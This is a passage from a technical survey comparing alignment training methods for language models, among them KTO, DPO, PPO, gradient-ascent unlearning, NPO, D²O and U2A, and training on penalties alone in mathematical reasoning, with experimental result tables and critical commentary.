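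KTO also treats surprising labels differently. DPO gives a weight of 0.99 to a pair that the model ranks opposite to the label by a margin of 5, which is a mistake if the label is wrong. KTO gives a weight of 0.007, out of a maximum of 0.25, to an answer labelled good whose $r$ is 5 below the reference point. It therefore largely ignores examples that strongly contradict the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects KTO from noise but can also stop it learning difficult examples. They expect DPO to work better when comparisons are clean and consistent.

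In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy after one pass through UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model:

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Varied hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
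| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to anyone without comparisons. There, KTO used only one answer from each pair, which halved its data, yet it beat DPO. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving ten bad ones for every good one. They gave each remaining good answer about 13 times the weight of a bad one, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

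KTO can thus learn mostly from bad examples, but the good ones still matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results on most benchmarks by giving the good examples somewhat more total weight than the bad. They suggest giving the bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxicity. Their labels came mainly from comparisons, so a "bad" answer was often just the worse of two reasonable ones. Labels collected one answer at a time could give different results.

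### DPO against PPO

In a controlled test, *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's public comparisons to train one model with DPO and another with a reward model and GRPO. As the DPO model moved further from the reference model, it became steadily better at predicting people's choices on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout training. When both models were at the same small KL divergence from the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate.

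This difference may arise because DPO learns from human judgements of a fixed set of answers, which resemble the policy's own answers less and less as it changes, while RLHF trains on the policy's current answers. RLHF's scores are only a model's estimates, though, and over-optimising for them can make its win rate fall too. The steady rise in this experiment may only mean that training stopped early enough.

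He and colleagues then added a reinforcement learning term to DPO's loss. This term uses the policy's own implicit reward to score newly generated answers. Training on it further raises the probability of answers that DPO has already made more likely, without a separate reward model or new human judgements. In their tests, the method beat DPO, PPO and GRPO on several benchmarks.

Other studies also found that newly generated answers help. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, in which a separate preference model labels pairs from the current policy, consistently beat DPO on fixed data. The separate model also judged generated answers more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. Swamy and colleagues had already found both results for summaries. But DPO performed about as well as PPO in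 Janiak and colleagues' 2025 comparison, so a fixed dataset is not always a disadvantage.

The most direct older comparison favours PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report that PPO did better than DPO in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. They had first improved PPO with large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model, so developers who run it with default settings may not see the same results.

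Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the comparisons minimises DPO's loss, and that some policies PPO can't reach minimise it too. In their example, the reference model gives two answers equal probability and never gives a third. After a comparison between the first two, a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time can still have the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out. The proof doesn't show that training usually finds such policies, but in a simulation with eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that no comparison covered from 0.11 to 0.23.

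Together, these studies suggest that the gains come more from newly generated answers and a separate judge than from PPO itself. DPO on fixed data looks like a good replacement for RLHF when the policy needs to change only a little. For larger changes, developers probably need to generate and judge new answers, which brings back much of the work that DPO was meant to avoid.

### What the rejected answers contribute during training

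DPO and PPO both raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others, so a change in one answer's probability does not show whether the raising or the lowering caused it. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, since revised), Wang, Wang and colleagues separate the two effects with a method they call endpoint probing.

The researchers finish training a model and record its answers to held-out prompts, the endpoints. They then return to checkpoints saved during training and, at each one, calculate the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints and the gradient of one half of the training loss. The dot product of these gradients is that half's score. If it is positive, a small step on that half alone would make the endpoints more likely. Because gradients add, the scores for the two halves sum to the score for the whole loss. The scores tracked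 the actual effect of single steps almost perfectly.

Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the preferred answers accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final answers, and the rejected answers had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred answers moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the rejected ones held it back, but later these effects reversed.

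The win rate fell when Wang and colleagues removed the half that was holding the model back, which was the rejected-answer half early in training and the preferred-answer half late. They interpret this half as a restraint on the other, much like regularisation. If the late effect of rejected answers is real, it may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT to unfamiliar requests.

PPO gave a different pattern. Answers with positive advantages consistently moved the model towards its endpoints, and those with negative advantages moved it away by slightly more, so the total was close to zero. GRPO gave a similar result on a tool-use task. Wang and colleagues suggest that making below-average answers less likely keeps the policy trying alternatives instead of settling on the first good answer it finds. That is plausible, but the scores don't show that the alternatives were better, and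 a total near zero doesn't explain how the policy reached its final answers. By contrast, a method that trained only on answers to forget moved the model steadily towards its endpoints.

An endpoint is whatever the model ended up writing, good or bad, so moving towards it is not necessarily an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether their findings could improve training. Changing DPO to emphasise preferred answers at first and rejected answers later raised the win rate, averaged over three runs, for each model they tried. Adjusting the strength of negative updates also improved PPO and GRPO. But some of the schedules for those two methods weakened the negative updates and others strengthened them, so the gains do not establish one right amount of learning from bad answers.

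## Training on bad answers alone

DPO needs a preferred answer in every pair, and KTO gave its best results when some of its examples were good. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) tried to train a model without any good answers to harmful requests. They borrowed from machine unlearning, which began as a way to protect privacy by removing the influence of particular data, such as one person's records, from a trained model without retraining it.

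They argue first that harmful answers cost less to collect than good ones. Developers can get harmful answers from user reports and from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and programs can do much of that work. A good answer to a difficult request usually needs a paid writer. They also argue that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers before trying to improve the good ones, because one harmful answer among hundreds can lose a user's trust. They accept that a model trained this way may answer a harmful request with nonsense.

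RLHF can be less expensive than the cost argument implies, since labellers can compare answers that the model wrote itself. Nonsense also isn't always a safe reply, because someone who asks about methods of suicide needs a better one. Still, a small developer with a few thousand reported answers and a single graphics processor may have few alternatives.

### Gradient ascent and two supporting losses

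Gradient ascent unlearning increases the SFT loss on a bad answer, so each step is an SFT step in reverse. In the three-answer example, one ascent step of size 1 on the harmful answer C changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to about 0.256, 0.425 and 0.318. B, the merely acceptable answer, gains more than twice as much as A, the good one, because B started with a higher probability.

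Yao and colleagues combine ascent with two other losses, so that training minimises

$$\epsilon_1 \log \pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{bad}}) \;-\; \epsilon_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_{\text{rand}} \mid x_{\text{bad}})\big] \;+\; \epsilon_3 \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{norm}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{norm}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

where the three values of ε set how much each part counts. The first part is gradient ascent on the bad answers. The second is ordinary SFT on random replies: for each harmful prompt, the model learns to give answers that belong to unrelated, harmless questions. The third keeps the model's predictions on normal prompts close to those of the original model, $\pi_0$. The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from RLHF's. It averages over the tokens that the original model favoured, so the penalty is large if the new model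 makes any of them rare.

The random replies are included partly because ascent is weak when the bad answer's probability is close to 1. The push on an answer's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so if C had a probability of 0.99, a step of size 1 would lower it only to 0.9898. A random reply that the model would hardly ever give gets a push of nearly full strength, and raising its probability lowers C's. The replies are also grammatical, which helps the model keep writing coherent text.

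Yao and colleagues adopted this combination after ascent alone failed on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. The loss covers only the answers in the dataset, so a model can make those extremely unlikely and still write similar ones. After about 1,000 batches, the model replied to harmful prompts with blank space, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated a heading for the answer without ever giving one.

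### The comparison with RLHF

For the main experiment, Yao and colleagues took harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which people labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and normal questions from TruthfulQA. They trained OPT-1.3B on 1,000 batches of two examples each. They also ran SFT and the full RLHF pipeline on the PKU data, mostly with default settings. Each test set had 200 prompts. In the table, all three versions of ascent include the KL term on normal questions:

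| Training | Harmful answers, unseen prompts | Share of tokens that are unique | Reward on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| SFT | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Ascent | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Ascent and random replies | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Ascent and a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the time that RLHF took on the same processor. Yao and colleagues conclude that it can align a model better than RLHF with far less computation.

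The saving in time is convincing, but the claim of better alignment is not. The version with random replies gave 14 harmful answers in 200, compared with 15 for RLHF. Plain ascent gave only six, but nine in ten tokens of its output were repeats, and Yao and colleagues describe its answers as mostly blanks or nonsense. It gave few harmful answers because it could barely answer at all.

The measured rate of harmful answers also falls when a model merely gets worse at answering. As a baseline, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary books, with no safety data. This lowered the harmful rate of OPT-1.3B to 34.5%, below the rate after SFT, and that of the larger OPT-2.7B from 52.5% to 16%. The program that judged the answers was itself trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yao and colleagues count this as a reason to trust it, but it may be best at recognising the kinds of harmful answer that ascent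 had just made unlikely, and its rating of a string of blanks means little.

The comparison of unlearning with RLHF used only OPT-1.3B, a small model. On OPT-2.7B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both versions of ascent brought the harmful rate to 4% or less, but adding random replies no longer kept the output varied. On Llama 2, the share of unique tokens was 0.96 with plain ascent and 0.17 with random replies, the reverse of the pattern on OPT-1.3B. The learning rates and weights differed between some of these runs, so the effect of the random replies is hard to isolate.

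The method also needed normal questions with answers, so it did not train on bad answers alone. Yao and colleagues found that these normal examples had to have the same format as the harmful ones. Otherwise the model could learn to respond to a prompt's format and ignore its content.

The version with a fixed refusal is more useful. Yao and colleagues replaced the random replies with one sentence, "I can't assist it.", and adjusted the weights of the three losses. The harmful rate was as low as with plain ascent, and the replies were readable. This method reintroduces a demonstration, though one that takes almost no effort to write. It can't teach the model where refusal should stop. The normal test questions covered general knowledge, so a model that also refused to give a bath bomb recipe would have scored just as well.

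Yao and colleagues had a similar result with false answers. After unlearning wrong answers to misleading questions, Llama 2 gave recognisably wrong answers to 8.5% of new misleading questions, down from 45.5%. But about 99% of the tokens in its output were repeats, so it had stopped answering, which the researchers say was their goal, and had not learned the facts.

### A loss with no lower limit

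Gradient ascent damages a model because it has no natural stopping point. The SFT loss on a demonstration can't go below zero, but ascent minimises the log-probability of the bad answer, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push against the bad answer also gets stronger as that answer becomes less likely, whereas the push from an unlikelihood penalty fades.

Five ascent steps on C lower its probability to 0.002. They also lower the probability of the good answer, A, from 0.20 to 0.12. A rises for the first two steps, then falls as B rises to 0.88. This is the squeezing effect from the previous section. Further steps would make B almost certain and barely change C. In a real network, they would also keep changing parameters that every other request depends on.

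Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 to slow this collapse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the idea as treating unlearning as preference optimisation. NPO takes DPO's loss, removes the preferred answer, and rescales what remains:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + \rho^{\beta}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}$$

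The ratio ρ starts at 1 and falls as the bad answer becomes less likely, and the loss can't go below zero. Differentiating it gives an ascent step multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

At the start, w is 1, so NPO's first step is the same as plain ascent's. With β at 1, w falls to 0.18 by the time the bad answer is a tenth as likely as before. The table shows what this does to the three answers, with steps of size 1:

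| Training on C as a bad answer | A (good) | B (acceptable) | C (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One step of either method | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Five ascent steps | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Five NPO steps (β = 1) | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Under ascent, the logarithm of C's probability eventually falls by a nearly constant amount at each step. Under NPO, its total fall grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the same damage takes exponentially longer. The damage can still happen because w never reaches zero.

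The protection depends on β. With β at 0.1, a bad answer has to become ten billion times less likely before w falls to 0.18. A 100-token answer reaches that point when each token's probability falls by only about a fifth. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the network. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) trained models to forget made-up author profiles, then tested what else the models had lost. Their baseline, which combined gradient ascent on the profiles with ordinary training on data to keep, cut OLMo-1B's accuracy on facts about the world from 48.7% to 0.9%. An optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss kept accuracy at 38.5%. Restricting part of the update to the neurons most involved in storing the profiles raised this to 42.7%, and the model reproduced fewer of the profiles.

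Yao and colleagues had suggested that large networks have enough capacity to tolerate ascent. The same baseline on Llama 2 7B offers some support, since accuracy on world facts fell only from 86.3% to 79.5%. But that model had also forgotten much less, as it still exactly reproduced the answers to 72.8% of the profiles' questions, compared with 85.3% before. The training may therefore have changed it less overall.

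### Harmful text among the preferred answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negating Negatives* that the preferred answers in public safety data are often unreliable, which weakens the case for keeping them and using DPO. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators labelled both answers unsafe in 47% of pairs and both safe in another 16%, leaving only 37% with one safe and one unsafe answer. In the safety data behind Llama 2, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs.

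As with answers C and D in the previous section, training on a pair of unsafe answers can make the less harmful one more likely. This may partly explain why SFT on the PKU data left OPT-1.3B's harmful rate at 38% in Yao and colleagues' test. It would also have weakened their RLHF baseline.

Duan and colleagues used an automatic classifier to check the preferred answers in two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It marked about 34% as toxic in one dataset and 8% in the other, though the paper's table and text disagree about which figure belongs to which dataset. Perspective, a tool that mainly detects openly offensive language, marked only 4% and 2%. The estimate of noise depends heavily on what counts as harmful.

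Duan and colleagues expect people to label bad answers more reliably than good ones, because one harmful element is enough to make an answer bad. But in their own check, the first classifier judged only 47% of the answers labelled unsafe by annotators to be harmful, compared with 41% of the whole dataset. Either the classifier misses many harmful answers or many of the bad labels are wrong too. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study noise in the bad answers.

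### The model's own answers as anchors

Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), keeps the human-labelled bad answers and replaces the preferred ones with answers that the model generates itself. For each prompt it takes K of these, $y_1$ to $y_K$, and minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right)$$

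This is DPO's loss with an average over the model's own answers in place of the single preferred answer. The loss rises if the policy makes those answers less likely while it lowers the probability of the bad answer. Averaging also reduces the effect of any one generated answer that is harmful. The general form allows different reference models for the generated answers and the bad answer, but the main experiments used the original model for both.

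The anchors work only if they are better than what the model normally writes. If the model generates them in its usual proportions, half of them are C. At the first step, the upward push on the anchors cancels out, leaving only the push against C. As the policy moves away, the anchors pull it back towards its old behaviour, including C. Duan and colleagues avoid this by adding an instruction while the model generates anchors, for example to leave out harmful content or to make the reply suitable for children, and removing it for training. If the instruction changes the anchors to 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, one step with α, β and the step size at 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.39 and 0.34. With the usual proportions, it gives 0.23, 0.36 and 0.41.

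The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, which had already been through instruction tuning. Duan and colleagues used one bad answer for each of 14,016 prompts, 11 instructions and about 154,000 generated anchors. Two reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and two others scored general quality. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca, giving priority to harmlessness. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean that Alpaca was better. MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, shows whether training damaged other abilities. IPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO are variants of DPO:

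| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Quality, first model | Quality, second model | Wins against Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | 2.08 | – | 38.6 |
| SFT on preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | −2.39 | 2.04 | 35.1% | 33.2 |
| SFT on the anchors | −1.44 | −13.53 | −2.18 | 2.05 | 40.7% | 27.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | −2.73 | 2.09 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
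| IPO | 0.55 | −12.21 | −2.53 | 2.11 | 24.4% | 38.5 |
| SLiC-HF | −1.40 | −12.61 | −1.92 | 2.20 | 39.3% | 38.7 |
| SimPO | −0.57 | −2.98 | −2.01 | 2.10 | 28.7% | 38.4 |
| DPO, one human pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | −1.97 | 2.14 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
| DPO, pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | −10.43 | −1.95 | 2.28 | 45.5% | 38.8 |
| DPO, anchors over bad answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | −1.91 | 2.12 | 52.4% | 38.6 |
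| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | −1.49 | 2.25 | 40.2% | 37.8 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 2.24 | 61.8% | 38.7 |

D²O produced the least harmful answers, even compared with DPO on the full dataset, which has more than 20 times as many pairs. More of the gain came from the anchors than from the new loss. Replacing the human-preferred answers with anchors lowered ordinary DPO's harmfulness score from −1.02 to −2.97, and using D²O's loss on the same data lowered it to −4.27. The score is imperfect, since the reward model that produced it was right on about 70% of test comparisons. But two student annotators who rated answers to 200 prompts also found D²O's the least harmful, and about as helpful as those of DPO on the full dataset.

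Gradient ascent hardly changed Alpaca. Every score except the win rate stayed close to the original model's, and MMLU didn't fall at all. Duan and colleagues call this result catastrophic unlearning, but it looks more like the ascent was too weak or too brief. Yao and colleagues had found that harmful answers stopped only long after the loss had risen sharply.

The test closest to training on bad answers alone has no anchors and uses the bad-answer half of DPO's loss, which is NPO's loss apart from a constant factor. Harmfulness fell to −0.91 and the win rate was 34.3%, almost the same as for DPO on the original human pairs. So for this dataset, adding the human-preferred answers to the bad ones made almost no difference.

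In another test, the model generated its anchors without the special instructions, and harmfulness fell only to 1.09. So although people supply only bad answers, D²O's success depends on a model that has already learned from earlier training to write harmless ones when asked.

The results on other models fit this account. On an instruction-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, D²O cut harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO cut it only to 4.30. On Phi-3-mini, which had already been trained with SFT and DPO, D²O lowered harmfulness only from −14.93 to −15.13, and plain SFT on the anchors lowered it slightly more, to −15.50. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select better anchors for Phi-3-mini, harmfulness barely changed, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

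### Choosing which bad answers to unlearn

Making a bad answer less likely can make a model worse. Suppose a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, so the dataset lists B as rejected, and the model can also give a harmful answer, C. One step of gradient ascent on the loss for B lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.12. Nearly all of that probability goes to C, which rises from 0.50 to 0.68. If A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and −1, the average reward falls from −0.15 to −0.42.

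Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, derive a way to predict this. If J is the model's average reward, then unlearning one bad answer with a small weight ω changes it by about

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)$$

Unlearning a bad answer helps when the parameter change that would make the answer more likely would also lower the reward. In the example, this is true of C but not of B. When Feng and colleagues applied the test to 150 groups of 32 bad answers from each of three datasets, unlearning some groups improved Llama 2's alignment, while unlearning others made it worse.

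Unlearning to Align (U2A) adds bad answers to the training set in order of their predicted benefit and gives each its own weight. On PKU's safety data, gradient ascent on every bad answer raised the average reward of Llama 3.1 8B from −19.8 to −18.0, and ascent with selected, weighted answers raised it to −7.6. NPO reached −18.0 without selection and −13.8 with it. NPO's loss avoids collapse, but on Llama 2 it raised the reward only from −20.4 to −20.0 without selection and to −19.6 with it.

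They then compared selected unlearning with PPO and DPO on UltraFeedback, the public set of comparisons about general helpfulness. The figures are win rates adjusted for length:

| Model | Original | PPO | DPO | Ascent with selection | NPO with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.9% | 17.1% | 16.6% | 20.1% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 14.7% | 14.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |

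Ascent with selection roughly matched both methods without training on any preferred answers. This is stronger evidence than Yao and colleagues' comparison because the experiment used larger models and measured whether the answers were good as well as harmless. But the two Llama models had already been through SFT and preference training. U2A also needs a reward score to decide which answers to unlearn, so any preferred answers used to train the reward model indirectly influence the result.

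U2A showed no clear advantage over PPO and DPO with Llama 2 on the safety data. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model was less able to infer good behaviour from the removal of bad behaviour, and that the bad answers in that dataset were noisier. Adding preferred answers to U2A's training improved its results, and adding more improved them further. When U2A used as many preferred answers as DPO and PPO, it did better than both. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model also has to learn what it should write.

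### Repairing a model after RLHF

Unlearning can also follow RLHF and correct what it got wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from a finished RLHF model and try to find the human comparisons behind its bad answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers 500 prompts, and a public reward model marks the answers that score below a threshold chosen by people.
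2. For each of these answers, a search looks for the comparisons that probably led the original reward model to score it highly. It represents each comparison by the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's last layer, then finds a set of nearby differences whose weighted average matches the bad answer.
3. Gradient steps in reverse weaken the effect of those comparisons on the original reward model.
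4. The policy trains against the altered reward model on the prompts it had answered badly. A KL penalty keeps it close to the RLHF model on the other prompts.

Deleting the comparisons and repeating RLHF would take more compute and might harm other answers, because a comparison that worsens the model's answer to one prompt may improve its answer to another.

The repair improved every model that Liu and colleagues tested. With GPT-4 as the judge, OPT-1.3B's win rate against its own SFT version rose from 68.0% after PPO to 78.5% after the repair, on dialogue prompts that neither stage had used. For Llama 2 7B's summaries, the win rate rose from 68.4% to 72.5%. The improvement was larger on the prompts that the model had originally answered badly than on all 500, so the repair may have slightly worsened some answers that had been satisfactory.

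The main results compare the model before and after the repair. But the repair also included outside judgements of 500 answers and another round of training, which might have helped without any unlearning. If unlearning does help, it gives developers a way to deal with misleading comparisons with few resources. It doesn't replace RLHF, because it works on the reward model and policy that RLHF produces.

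### Whether unlearned content returns

Several studies have tested whether further training restores what a model has unlearned. They mostly concern knowledge, such as facts about invented authors or hazardous biology, and the results may differ for harmful answers. Unlearning of knowledge has held up poorly. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the methods tested withstood fine-tuning, and after 200 steps the models had regained nearly all of their performance on questions about hazardous biology. For the older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore performance, although the text contained none of the forgotten material.

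*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that NPO's effect could also be reversed by a little over 100 steps of retraining on part of the forgotten data. The result depends on how intensive the retraining is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found negligible recovery at a very low learning rate, but at twice that rate, after ten passes through the data, NPO's recovery score reached 0.82. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. The method presented in *BLADE* (2026) still lost some of its effect after a single pass through the forgotten data. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, storing a model's parameters at lower precision can revive forgotten knowledge, so fine-tuning may not even be necessary.

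*SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that ascent often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. That matters less when the aim is to change how a model answers, since a model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon even if it retains the knowledge. These studies compare unlearning methods with one another, so they don't show whether behaviour learned through RLHF would last longer. But if suppressed answers return as easily as suppressed facts, a developer who trains a model to unlearn harmful answers could accidentally bring them back by later fine-tuning it on something harmless.

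*Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests a remedy for that case that takes little computation. The developer saves the change in parameters that unlearning produced and adds it again after each round of fine-tuning. This works only while the developer controls the model, for example by offering fine-tuning as an online service, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can fine-tune them without adding the change back.

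## When penalising wrong answers is enough

Experiments with harmful answers can't clearly show what a model learns from penalties alone, because a model that has stopped making sense also stops giving harmful answers. Mathematics is a better test because the model's own mistakes can serve as the bad examples, and a program can check every final answer and give no credit for nonsense.

### Reinforcement learning split in half

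Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and Qwen3-4B, a newer general model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program gave +1 to those with the right final answer and −1 to the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses both signals. Zhu and colleagues also trained one version only on the correct solutions and another only on the wrong ones, both without a KL penalty.

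They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they sampled n solutions to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that k solutions drawn from the n are all wrong. With one correct solution out of four, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Zhu and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model and 64 from the smaller one.

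Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@k for large k also depends on how varied the model's answers are. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's Pass@8 is more than 99%, while the second's is still 50%.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. AIME 2025 is a harder competition:

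| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 8 attempts | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

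On MATH, training with penalties alone came within a point of PPO at one attempt and lost no accuracy at 256. Training with rewards alone also improved the first attempt, but it made the model's answers less varied. Zhu and colleagues say the rewards-only model falls below the untrained one beyond eight attempts, though on MATH it was already behind at four. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, and the penalties-only model led the untrained one by just two of them at 256 attempts.

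Qwen3-4B can answer directly or think at length first, and Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer directly. With penalties alone, it reached 94.0% on MATH at one attempt, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and no improvement from rewards alone. But without any of this training, the same model scored 94.5% with its thinking mode on, so the penalties mostly gave it access to an ability it already had.

### What a penalty does to each token

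Zhu and colleagues explain the results with a simplified loss, in which a penalty lowers the probability of each token in a wrong solution. If the model wrote token $s$ with probability $p_s$, the logits change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_s = -\,p_s(1-p_s), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\,p_s\,p_v \quad (v \neq s)$$

A penalty lowers the score of the token the model chose and raises the scores of the alternatives, while a reward does the opposite. As in the squeezing effect, a penalty mostly favours alternatives that the model already found likely. A token with a probability near 1, such as a routine piece of grammar, hardly changes even when it appears in a wrong solution. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows and don't teach it new behaviour.

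The protection for likely tokens also applies to confident mistakes. The push against a wrong token falls from 0.25 when its probability is 0.5 to about 0.01 when its probability is 0.99.

These formulas don't fully explain why penalties preserve variety better than rewards do. With unlimited samples the two would have the same effect, because the probabilities of right and wrong solutions add up to one, and raising the first total lowers the second equally. In the three-answer example, count A and B as correct and C as wrong. The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in training divides each probability by its value when the model wrote the solution, so a single sample initially moves the logits like an SFT step or its reverse:

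| Sampled answer | Chance | Signal | A's logit | B's logit | C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Reward | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | Reward | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | Penalty | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The two rewards, weighted by their chances, add up to changes of +0.10, +0.15 and −0.25, the same as the weighted penalty. But the individual steps differ, because rewarding A lowers B, which is just as correct, while penalising C raises both. With only eight solutions per problem, chance decides which correct solutions get rewarded, and the effects can accumulate until the model rarely writes the others.

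Rewards also keep changing the model on problems it already solves, whereas penalties stop because there are no wrong answers left to penalise. Zhu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Training with rewards alone quickly concentrated the model's token probabilities on a few choices, while training with penalties alone left them nearly as spread out as before.

The same reasoning suggests that penalties should fail when nearly every solution the model writes is wrong. They would push the model away from almost all of its output and give it little information about how to find the rare correct solution.

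### Other models and harder tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models almost always got wrong. For the standard method they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, puzzles | Llama, puzzles |
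|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Rewards and penalties | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Penalties only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Rewards only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |

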